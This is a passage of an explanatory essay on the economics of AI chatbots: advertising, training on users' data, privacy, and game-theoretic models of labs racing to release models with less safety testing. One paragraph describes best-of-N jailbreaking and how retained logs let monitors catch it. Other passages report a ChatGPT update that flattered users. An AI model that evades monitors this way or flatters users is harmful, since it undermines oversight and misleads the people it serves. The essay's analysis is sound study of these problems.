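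Providers can do more to prevent the harm than advise users, because their design choices are evidently part of the cause. The same design may suit one person and harm another, so an average over all users can hide harm to a few. Surveys of existing users also can't easily show whether chatbots make people unhappy, since people may seek out a chatbot because they are already unhappy. Platformer treats the results as a warning to companies that build chatbots to maximize engagement.

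### Keeping advertisements out of the answers

OpenAI's main safeguard is its promise to keep advertisements separate from the answers, although it uses the conversation to choose which advertisement to show. When advertising began, people on the Free plan could turn off advertisements if they accepted fewer messages a day.

Separating ads from a chatbot's answers protects people better than a label alone. Ji and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues showing that people can miss a sponsored recommendation inside an answer even when the answer discloses it. They also cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising label on a product that people had asked about made the AI seem less neutral, so they trusted it less.

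Even a perfect separation leaves people wondering what the company does with their words. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, which Ji and colleagues also cite, 27 percent said advertising would make them less willing to let an assistant personalize its answers. Someone who hides an illness for this reason gets worse medical advice, so advertising can reduce user safety even if it doesn't change how the model responds to the same information.

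Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's promise. They could open matched accounts with and without advertisements, ask both the same few thousand questions about products, and compare how often the answers name an advertiser. An assistant rarely answers the same question twice in the same words, so they would need many repetitions to distinguish real differences from chance. They would also have to compare versions of the model over time. If a company chose between new versions partly by how much revenue they brought in, it would tend to pick the ones that steer conversations towards shopping. Both accounts would then receive the same biased model, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

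The rule also doesn't limit how long conversations last. An answer that no advertiser has influenced can still end with an unnecessary question that invites another message, which earns the provider money whenever the next screen has room for an advertisement. A rule against such questions would be difficult to write because some questions are useful, like those a good doctor asks. It would be easier to have companies publish the measures they use to decide whether to release a new version. This would have revealed much sooner how important return rates were at OpenAI.

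According to Ji and colleagues, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about advertising in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors. The ban would end payment in attention for children's use of assistants, but providers would still want to keep those children as users until they are old enough to subscribe.

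## Payment in data: conversations, privacy and safety

An AI provider can profit from a conversation without showing an advertisement beside it. It may use what the user writes to train its next model, choose advertisements for another app, or identify people who misuse the service. Companies often ask for permission for all three uses at once, although only identifying misuse is plainly about safety.

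### Following one conversation

Suppose a man uses ChatGPT's Free plan to organise a walking holiday and mentions that his knee hurts. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects what he types and uploads, along with details of his device and his approximate location. It may monitor the conversation for fraud and misuse. Depending on his settings, it may also store the detail about his knee and use it to tailor later answers.

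He may see an advertisement for boots because he mentioned the holiday. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI chooses advertisements from the current conversation and, if personalization is on, from past conversations and memories. It does not place them near health topics, so none should appear beside his remarks about the knee. The boot seller receives only totals, such as views and clicks, but under its privacy policy OpenAI may receive information from advertisers about his purchases.

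Unless a user opts out, OpenAI may train its models on their conversations, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. Even if they have opted out, the company may train on an entire conversation if they click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it or has already detached it from their account.

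### Defaults for free, paid and business users

Paying for a personal plan seldom changes the terms for training on a user's conversations. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for business and education accounts. The table compares the main providers.

| Provider | Trains on free users' conversations | Paid personal plans | Organizations | Uses conversations to choose advertisements |
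|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless they opt out | Same | Not by default | Yes, on Free and Go |
| Anthropic | Yes, unless they switch it off | Same | Separate commercial terms, no training by default | No advertising business |
| Google | Yes, unless they turn off Keep Activity | Same | Separate terms | No, as of May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes, if signed in and not opted out | No training on use inside Microsoft 365 apps | No | Yes, if settings allow |
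| Meta | Yes, with no clear way to opt out in 2025 | No separate terms found | Mainly a consumer service | Yes, in most countries |

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes training as something the user chooses to allow, but Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reports that the setting is on by default for new users. Google's entry comes from its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers both subscribers and free users. Microsoft also excludes users under 18 and everyone in several countries, including Brazil and South Korea.

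Subscribers who pay $20 for ChatGPT or Claude get no better terms than free users on the use of their data for training, which suggests that the zero price is not the main reason for collecting it. Organizations do get better terms, but they have trade secrets to protect and lawyers to read the contract, so knowledge and bargaining power probably matter more than payment itself. Payment does make a difference for advertising, since a ChatGPT user who upgrades to Plus no longer sees advertisements or has conversations used to choose them.

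Ordinary users would struggle to find all this out. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford team read 28 documents from six American developers by hand, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and compared them using a scheme based on California's privacy law. OpenAI's terms alone were spread over six documents. The main policies often left out practices that appeared only in a help page or a notice for one product.

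The researchers concluded that all six companies train on users' conversations by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some conversations indefinitely. Four companies appeared to train on children's conversations. Google used conversations from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in.

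King and colleagues assume that a company uses any data it says it "may" use, unless it expressly rules this out. This is a cautious way to read a contract, but it cannot show how much data a company actually uses. The terms also change quickly. In 2025, Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, but it now includes them after steps such as blurring faces.

### Why rivals may not offer more privacy

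A rival could try to win users by collecting less data. The OECD notes that some people changed messaging services when Facebook announced it was buying WhatsApp. But it also notes that competition authorities had seen firms compete on privacy in only a minority of cases. It suggests that firms may feel little pressure to stand out on privacy, and that consumers find privacy hard to judge.

Some people also give up on protecting their data. *Quality considerations in the zero-price economy* (2018), a note from the European consumers' federation BEUC, draws on a British report which found that people disliked how firms handled their data but felt powerless to change it. A Norwegian study of Facebook, Google and Windows 10 found that the companies made the more private options harder to choose. Both studies predate today's assistants, but resignation would still keep f, the visible share, near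 zero for a protection that people want.

On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to select the posts and advertisements they see. Users cannot opt out (Nusca, 2025) except by avoiding the assistant (MacRumors, 2025). Meta excludes topics such as health, religion and politics when choosing advertisements, but its announcement does not include a commitment to do the same for posts (Meta, 2025). The change did not apply in the European Union or the United Kingdom, where privacy law is stricter.

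Anthropic is a better test because it once had stricter terms than its rivals. Until September 2025, it trained only on the conversations of consumers who had opted in. It then adopted its rivals' default, and the number of free Claude users still grew by more than 60 percent in early 2026. The change evidently did not stop people from joining, though the Pentagon dispute and new features may have hidden some losses.

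### When one person's data reveals another's

Competition can fail to protect privacy even if everybody reads and understands the terms. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) models a monopolist that needs its users' consent. The monopolist still collects too much data, because people who share their own data also help it infer facts about others.

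In an example with invented numbers, two sisters, Ana and Bea, would each lose $10 a year if an AI provider learned about an illness that runs in the family. If only one of them shares her conversations, the provider learns everything about her and 70 percent as much about her sister, who therefore loses $7. Sharing also makes the assistant more useful, which is worth $4 a year to the sister who shares.

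| | Bea shares | Bea does not share |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana shares** | Each loses $6 | Ana loses $6, Bea loses $7 |
| **Ana does not share** | Ana loses $7, Bea loses $6 | Neither gains or loses |

If Bea keeps her conversations private, Ana would need $10 to part with hers. Once Bea shares, Ana has already lost $7 of privacy and would need only $3, so she shares in return for the $4 of convenience. Bea reasons the same way, so both share, and each is $6 worse off than if neither had. If the provider gains $5 from what it learns about each sister, the three together are still $2 worse off.

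The default setting matters here because neither sister has a reason to change it alone. Whether sharing starts switched on or off, it stays that way.

A more private rival has the same difficulty. It can offer Ana $3 of privacy in exchange for $4 of convenience, so she refuses. It could give each sister the full $10 of privacy only if both moved together. Ana's choice therefore reflects 30 percent of what privacy for both would be worth to her, as if f were 0.3, even though nobody has hidden anything from her.

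*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) finds that, in its model, competition between platforms does not correct the low price of data and may reduce welfare further. The paper identifies conditions under which people would be better off with no data market, and proposes sharing data through a mediator instead.

Assistants collect information about third parties. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. OpenAI uploads the address books of users who connect their contacts, including entries for people who have never used its services. But nobody has measured how much one person's conversations with an assistant lower the price of another's data, and 70 percent may be far too high for unrelated people.

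There is also an opposite effect. A conversation that helps correct a model's mistakes benefits everyone who uses the model, so people deciding only for themselves might share too little for training. OpenAI appeals to this shared benefit with a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticize as an attempt to make users feel guilty. The benefit is still real, but it is a better argument for training on a conversation after removing personal details than for using the conversation to choose somebody's advertisements.

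### From users to data to better models

The value of data also affects how hard providers compete. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe a feedback loop in which users supply questions, corrections and preferences, the developer uses them to improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. Developers train models first on large, mostly public collections of text. Users' conversations help more with specialized tasks and unusual questions, which are hard for developers to anticipate.

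In the two-firm model, this loop raises m, the net revenue per user. Suppose each user's data improves the assistant enough to attract h more users, whose data attracts more in turn. A user who would otherwise be worth m is then worth

m + hm + h²m + … = m/(1 − h)

With m at $20, raising h from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the value of a user from about $21 to $40. Firms then supply about twice as much of any safety that users can see and want, but they also have about twice the incentive to drop any protection that puts users off. Early users are worth most because firms can use their data for longest, which gives firms a reason to release models sooner.

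The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue that companies often overrate such loops. They say data gives a lasting advantage only if more of it keeps improving the product and rivals cannot achieve the same improvement by other means. If a service has a billion users, one more conversation about boiling eggs will barely improve it. A newcomer could learn more from that conversation, or could pay people to write and grade answers.

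Claude's history supports the skeptics. In December 2025, ChatGPT had more than 150 times as many daily users on phones as Claude, and until that September Anthropic had trained on consumers' conversations only if they opted in. Yet Claude brought in about three times as much revenue per user, when it should have been far behind if the volume of conversations determined quality. Providers also don't train on most business conversations, and they would be reluctant to give up that data if it were worth more than the sale.

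The data probably still has some value. Anthropic is unlikely to have changed its default without expecting a benefit, and King and colleagues note that developers have already used much of the text available online. h seems most likely to be small but positive, so payment in data probably adds much less to m than the hope of future subscriptions.

### Does collecting data make assistants safer?

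Providers also defend data collection on safety grounds. When Anthropic (2025) extended retention to five years for users who allow training, it cited model development and safety improvements. This defense is partly sound, because a provider must be able to detect an attack to stop it.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the clearest example. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a one-in-200 chance, at least one of 400 will succeed about 87 percent of the time. A monitor may miss this pattern if it checks each request and then discards it, but can detect it if the requests are kept for a few weeks. Anthropic expects the same to be true of espionage and extortion campaigns.

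Stored conversations have other safety uses. Google uses them to update the filters that detect dangerous requests. Microsoft lets outside research organizations study how people look for extremist material through Copilot. If OpenAI detects a serious safety concern, it can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's.

Looking for misuse requires less data than OpenAI and Google collect. ChatGPT's temporary chats show no advertisements and are not used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. With Keep Activity off, Google stops training on new conversations unless the user sends feedback, but it stores them for 72 hours and may still have people review them for safety. Both companies can therefore look for misuse without permission to use conversations for training or advertising.

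A 72-hour record would miss harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on an assistant. Studying them takes weeks or months of conversations, but only from some users. In the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, the 981 recruits used ChatGPT for four weeks and reported on their own wellbeing, which scanning the general public's conversations could not have measured as directly. Volunteers may differ from other users, which is a reason to recruit them carefully but not to keep everyone's conversations for years.

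More data can also make a model worse if the data measures the wrong thing. For example, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

### Where privacy and safety conflict

Some protections involve a trade-off between privacy and safety. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept all requests to its Mythos-class models, and the answers, for 30 days. This applies even to organizations that had agreements under which it stored nothing. By default no employee can read the conversations, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records every exception. The organizations with those agreements still lose a privacy protection they had chosen, and the benefit goes mostly to people whom an attacker might harm.

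In the two-firm model, this protection has a negative f and a large outside benefit, so competition should discourage it. Anthropic could perhaps adopt it without losing many customers because its most capable model had few close substitutes, much as the owners of luxury cars in New York seldom left a strict garage. It also kept the old terms for its other models, so a bank that insisted on zero retention could stay with a weaker one. If a rival offered an equally capable model and stored nothing, Anthropic would lose more customers.

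Another drawback of scanning is that most of the people it flags may be innocent. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter correctly classifies 99 percent of both dangerous and harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of its alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a filter is used to detect something rare.

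Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a violation, and the safety scores for up to seven years. The company may also use flagged conversations to train its safety filters, even if the user has not allowed training. A crime novelist whose questions about poisons are wrongly flagged therefore has less privacy than someone who asks about gardening. A second check that quickly cleared innocent conversations would help the novelist and leave reviewers with fewer conversations to read.

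Age checks create a similar problem. To avoid showing advertisements to children, OpenAI estimates ages from signals such as the hours when people use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss, so it must examine adults' behavior too. Anthropic bars everyone under 18 from Claude, but when King and colleagues examined its terms, it did not verify ages before people opened accounts. That required less data from adults but did less to keep children out.

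In other cases, privacy and safety don't conflict. Better security protects users from theft without reducing their privacy, and promptly deleting old conversations leaves less to steal. Models sometimes memorize personal details and reproduce them, so removing those details before training protects people, including some who never used the service.

### Data compared with attention

A provider that earns from attention benefits from long use, but one that earns from data can benefit from a short conversation. A programmer who pastes in an error message and leaves after two minutes may provide more useful data than someone who chats all evening. A provider that earns from data therefore loses little by telling a lonely user to call a friend. It loses more by deleting conversations early, asking permission before training on them, or advising users not to reveal more than they need to.

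The threat of leaving also protects users' privacy less well than it protects their time. When people quit, the provider can no longer sell their attention, but it may already have trained on their data. Anthropic explains that withdrawing permission stops future training on a user's data but doesn't remove the data from models it has already trained. A user who discovers a company's poor privacy practices after three years can punish it only by withholding future data.

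Stored data can also make leaving harder. An assistant that remembers someone's work, family and preferences is more useful than a rival that has yet to learn them, so memory raises stickiness, t, as well as m. If it raises m from $20 to $22 and t from $10 to $12, the ratio m/t falls from 2 to about 1.8. The provider then has less reason to compete for users with visible safety, although each user is more valuable. Tools that let people transfer their stored data to another assistant reduce this effect, but they also immediately give the new provider several years of personal history.

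## Releasing early: competition and harm to outsiders

A provider that wants to win users' data and loyalty before its rivals do can release its next model sooner by testing it for less time. Testing before release is a kind of safety that takes time as well as money. People waiting for the new model notice the delay, but users have little reason to reward a provider for an extra month of testing, because many of the dangers it can uncover threaten outsiders.

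### Two firms choose a release date

*AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi and colleagues, models this choice with two firms, each of which has a new AI system that may be dangerous. Each firm can release its system immediately, or test it privately for the first of two periods and then decide whether to release it. A firm with a safe system earns 1 in each period that it has the market to itself. A dangerous system causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released, and the firm then withdraws it and pays a liability, L. The total harm to society, D, may be much larger than L.

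The two systems' risks can be correlated, because firms that build their models in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes. The firm that releases first also gains an advantage. If its system proves safe and the rival arrives a period later, it keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than one half. (This k is unrelated to the lost advertising revenue in the earlier formula.)

Suppose each system has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous, L is 5, k is 0.8, both periods count equally and testing detects every dangerous system. An untested release by itself loses 0.2 on average, because it earns 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 5 with probability 0.2. A monopolist would test first and earn an average of 0.8 over the two periods, instead of the 0.6 it would earn by releasing untested.

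With a rival and a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' risks, both systems are safe with probability 0.72, and each firm has the only safe system with probability 0.08. If both firms wait, each gets half the market when both systems are safe and all of it when only its own is safe, so its expected profit is 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44. If both release immediately, they split the first period's loss, at 0.1 each, and are then in the same position as if they had waited, so each expects to earn 0.34. The table gives one firm's expected profit in every case.

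| Correlation of risks | Both wait | This firm alone releases early | This firm alone waits | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.472 | 0.288 | 0.38 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, releasing earns 0.456 instead of 0.44, because the firm loses 0.2 early but gains an extra 30 percent of the market later, worth 0.216 on average. If the rival releases, releasing earns 0.34 instead of 0.224. Both firms therefore release, so neither gains a lead, and both end up 0.1 worse off than if they had waited.

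With no correlation, each firm's best choice is to copy the other. If each expects the other to wait, both wait and earn 0.48. If either expects the other to release, it releases too, because waiting alone would earn only 0.288. Choi and colleagues call the outcome where both release a race driven by fear of missing out. Releasing early is a more attractive gamble when the rival does it too, because the two firms then split the first period's loss while the market share at stake stays the same.

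Correlation matters because a lead is useful only against a competitor with a safe product. The more alike the systems are, the more often both turn out safe and compete. In this example, once the correlation exceeds one sixth, releasing early is the better choice whatever the rival does. The size of the lead matters even more. With the correlation back at 0.5, both firms would wait if k were below about 0.64.

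The analysis so far has left out harm to outsiders because firms respond only to L. Suppose a dangerous system does total harm of 20, and a safe one benefits users as much as it benefits the firm. Society then gains 1.76 if both firms wait and loses 0.64 if both release early. The race therefore lowers the firms' combined payoff by 0.2 and society's by 2.4. Raising liability, a regulatory remedy, would bring these two losses closer together.

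### Waiting for somebody else to try it

Imperfect tests can produce the opposite distortion. When private testing misses some dangers, a firm can learn from its rival's release, and it learns a great deal if the two systems are alike. Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, tests detect 85 percent of dangers and k is only 0.55, with the other numbers unchanged. By the paper's formulas, each firm earns 0.30 if both release and 0.26 if both wait. But a firm that waits while its rival releases earns 0.36, since the rival takes the whole risk and reveals whether the technology is safe. A firm that releases alone earns 0.24. So both firms wait, although each would earn more if both released.

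Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profit. Firms that wait to free-ride on a rival's experiment can unintentionally protect outsiders. If users again gain as much as firms, waiting is better for society in this example once the total harm exceeds about 11, a little over twice the liability. More generally, Choi and colleagues find that when the harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society does best if nobody releases early.

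The paper also predicts which distortion will occur when liability equals one period's profit. If the chance of danger is just over one half, firms with a large enough first-mover advantage race to release. As that chance rises, they begin to wait for each other, and above about 73 percent no firm releases early, whether or not the firms compete.

All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous system before it does further harm. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days, but no developer can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The firms in the model also cannot spend more on safety while keeping the same release date, a choice central to other models of AI races.

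### Splitting resources between speed and safety

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Here Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power for each purpose, and A and B measure how productively the firm uses them. A firm's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are s to 1. The important term, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

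Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a firm with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster quadruples its computing power for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. If θ is zero, its safety also doubles, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 95 percent. If θ is 2, its safety halves and the chance falls to 82 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that, for two identical firms, cheaper computing makes the race safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when it is above.

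The researchers also find that a very large subsidy to one firm can make a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because its rivals no longer threaten it and it can be careful. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to a firm that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its competitor. They solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, so these are patterns they observed rather than theorems.

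In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole puts more of the pool into speed and less into safety, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

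When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose by racing. In an invented example, four firms compete for a prize of 100, with a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, whether or not it took part. Each competing firm expects to gain 10 from the prize (a quarter of 100, times the 40 percent chance of no catastrophe) and lose 60 from the catastrophe, for a net of −50. A firm that drops out expects −60 if the others carry on just as dangerously, so it stays in. The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical number. According to a UChicago Harris article on the paper (2026), they may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough to work on safety and capability together.

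*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about who moves first. If a catastrophe would hit all competitors equally, the risk doesn't affect a firm's choice between leading and following, so only the prize matters to its decision. But this assumes that the firm's restraint would hardly change the risk.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that assumption and reach a more hopeful result. Two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, so the leader can reduce it by pausing. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

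Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and by 5 percent if they kept pace with safety research. If getting ahead of safety research brings a constant risk of disaster, the firms do better by both keeping pace with it once that risk is above about 5 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. People who own no shares in the firms would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

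*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a race among three labs through the period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. Gan takes the length of the race, 18 months, and its 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that speed. In the model, a common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. The gap between racing and the common rule is the model's own result, but it depends heavily on the scenario's inputs.

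### Which conclusions hold up

The models differ in what firms choose, what they know and who can cause a disaster. Comparing the models shows which claims depend on particular assumptions.

| Claim | Support | Where it weakens or fails |
|---|---|---|
| A bigger reward for being first makes firms hurry | Choi and colleagues, Gan | It makes no difference if the danger is so high that nobody would release early |
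| More firms make the race more dangerous | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan | Each lab may slow down if every newcomer adds its own danger, though total risk still rises in Gan's calculations |
| Greater danger slows firms down | Choi and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh | Firms may race at a loss if one firm's restraint barely changes the danger |
| One careful firm makes its rivals more careful | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals slow only part of the way in Gan's model, and helping a slightly more careful firm can backfire in that of Jensen and colleagues |

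The claim in the first row is the most robust, and Gan adds an unusual test of it. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases come late and leave things out, so they would have a smaller effect.

The last row matters most to a company deciding what to do alone. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may gain. Convincing them is difficult. In the two-period game, if one firm promised to wait, its rival would also wait if the risks were uncorrelated, but would still release early at a correlation of 0.5.

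### Don't buyers reward safety?

Buyers often pay for safety, and makers of cars and baby products advertise it. An objection to the idea of a race to the bottom is that competition harms safety only where the danger falls on third parties. If advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, the customers could choose the careful developer. Car buyers have not always paid for safety. Ford once offered seat belts as a $27 option and only 2 percent of its buyers took them, but on this view Ford was giving drivers what they wanted.

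Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, replied that the objection uses "safety" in another sense. Competition will supply the safety that helps a company win customers. Dafoe is concerned with the safety left over after buyers' demand is met, which doesn't help any company win. Jensen and colleagues allow for the same distinction, noting that θ may be low or even negative for self-driving cars because few people would buy one that did not perform well and safely. In the two-firm model, the leftover safety is whatever has a visible share near zero or negative, together with protections that benefit only outsiders.

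Dafoe also argued that a contest can push people into risks that fall on themselves, so harm to third parties is not the whole problem. The pressure is greatest when competitors are level, because that is when a little more effort changes the result most. The release game supports this. If the total harm from a dangerous system were only 5, so that the firms bore all of it, both would still release early at a correlation of 0.5, and each would earn 0.1 less than if both had waited.

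Gan's calculations suggest that both sides have identified an important cause of the extra catastrophe risk from racing. If racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 65 percent of that extra risk, and each lab's disregard for the danger it imposes on the others accounts for the rest. If the chance is 25 percent, the contest's share falls to 44 percent. These shares are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. They exclude harm to people outside the labs, and including it would strengthen the objector's case.

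### What is known about testing time

The best-known evidence of shortened testing is a Financial Times investigation from April 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with o3. People involved described the newer tests as less thorough and short of resources, and sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

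The comparison overstates the change if newer tests run faster, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But people still need time to think of new ways to misuse a model, and the complaint about thoroughness came from people doing the testing. ChatGPT's flattering update came out in the same month, but that was a failure to protect users rather than outsiders, and OpenAI could have caught it without much more time by listening to its testers.

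OpenAI has also described giving outside organizations early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. This makes a late start less likely because testing can overlap with development. OpenAI lets some of these organizations test with the safeguards removed to see what the model could help an attacker do. Early tests give less certainty about the finished model, which may behave differently from the version tested.

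OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1 and days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3. The timing looked like racing, though Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports evidence that the model was already under way. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but had not set its date. Customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the code red.

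Those customers, who included the legal startup Harvey, the note-taking company Notion and Shopify, were judging how well the model worked, so their trials are little evidence of whether OpenAI had examined it for misuse. Simo told reporters that the company releases models only when it is confident that it has followed its safety procedures. On the same day, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Unlike most outsiders, the family of someone killed this way may be able to identify the assistant involved, so a court can at least consider making the company pay.

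By late 2026 the worry had shifted to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) adds that staff accuse managers of putting growth, investment and the race with China ahead of safety. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, made a similar complaint in a letter resigning from Anthropic in February 2026, writing that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted by Choi and colleagues).

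These accounts come from people well placed to know, but they don't show how many releases competition has brought forward, or by how long. A better record would list, for every major model, the dates when testers received the final version, when they reported any serious problem, and when the model was released. Researchers could then check whether the gaps between these dates shrink in the weeks after a rival's launch.

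### What a company gains by being early

A company may release a product early to win free users, business customers, investors or a lead in research. Delay affects each of these rewards differently, and only the first has much to do with the zero price.

The code red was mainly about people who use ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman moved resources towards improving it and postponed other projects, including advertising, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 and added it to its search engine and other products the same day. OpenAI was willing to delay revenue to keep users, but it is less clear that it would lose many of them by releasing later. Suppose a month's extra testing lost ChatGPT 1 percent of its weekly users, or 12 million people. If each is worth $20, the illustrative value used earlier for a free user who might subscribe, the loss would be $240 million, well under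 1 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue at its July 2026 rate.

Business customers provide more of OpenAI's revenue, and they compare models closely. Kahn notes that Claude had become especially popular with companies for writing software, and that OpenAI hoped GPT-5.2 would win some of them back. A company can test a model before buying it and insist on security in the contract, so this competition may reward some kinds of safety. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, notes that how AI firms choose to make money may raise or lower their customers' demand for safety. But even a demanding customer mostly wants to protect itself. A bank will ask whether the assistant leaks its records, but it has less reason to ask whether the same model helps criminals attack a hospital.

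Prices also change the incentive to release early. In the main version of the release game, two firms share the market without reducing the profit from each customer, which suits free services because the price cannot fall below zero. An extension in the paper's appendix lets competition reduce that profit. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, if profit per customer falls by more than about 7 percent, releasing early is no longer each firm's best choice whatever its rival does. The lead is then worth less, and both firms will wait if each expects the other to. The price floor may therefore encourage early release, even though it strengthens competition on the kinds of safety that users can see.

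This does not hold in general. In the cases the paper considers, where liability is lower and testing is imperfect, price competition widens the conditions under which firms race to release even though they would jointly be better off waiting. It weakens each firm's incentive to release early, but weakens their joint incentive more.

Investors are harder to study because they rarely attribute a decision to a single release date. They pay for expected future profits, so a launch may matter to them mainly as evidence that a company is keeping up. Choi and colleagues cite figures showing that the valuations of leading private AI companies have doubled roughly every six months. When valuations rise that fast, managers may fear that a three-month delay before a funding round would make their company look as if it were falling behind, even if it lost no customers.

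A company can gain a research lead without releasing a model, by using its strongest model internally to help build the next one. Choi and colleagues call this an intelligence feedback loop. Postponing the public launch protects people from fraudsters who would have used the model, but it doesn't slow this loop. In Gan's model of the race, the labs' payoffs don't depend on customers, and the labs race anyway. Charging free users would therefore do little about this part of the problem.

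Where a lab gets the computing power for safety work also matters. As Gan explains in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety work more time, while taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. A lab that slows its free service to free computing power for safety research therefore develops new capabilities as quickly as before.

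### Developers ask to be slowed down

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and by September 2024 it had 33,707 signatures. Later calls came from inside the industry. Fudenberg and Koh record that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

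A company may sincerely want a rule that delays releases and still release early if there isn't one. In the release game, both firms would be better off if something made them wait, though competition law may limit what they can agree between themselves. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita's view that calls for common rules "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint", because such rules relieve every firm of pressure from its rivals. Critics suspect that established companies want government intervention to protect themselves and their profits from newcomers. A company could have both motives, since a rule that slows everyone also preserves the leader's position.

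At the end of September 2026, five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia joined a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it doesn't limit the pace of development, so each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

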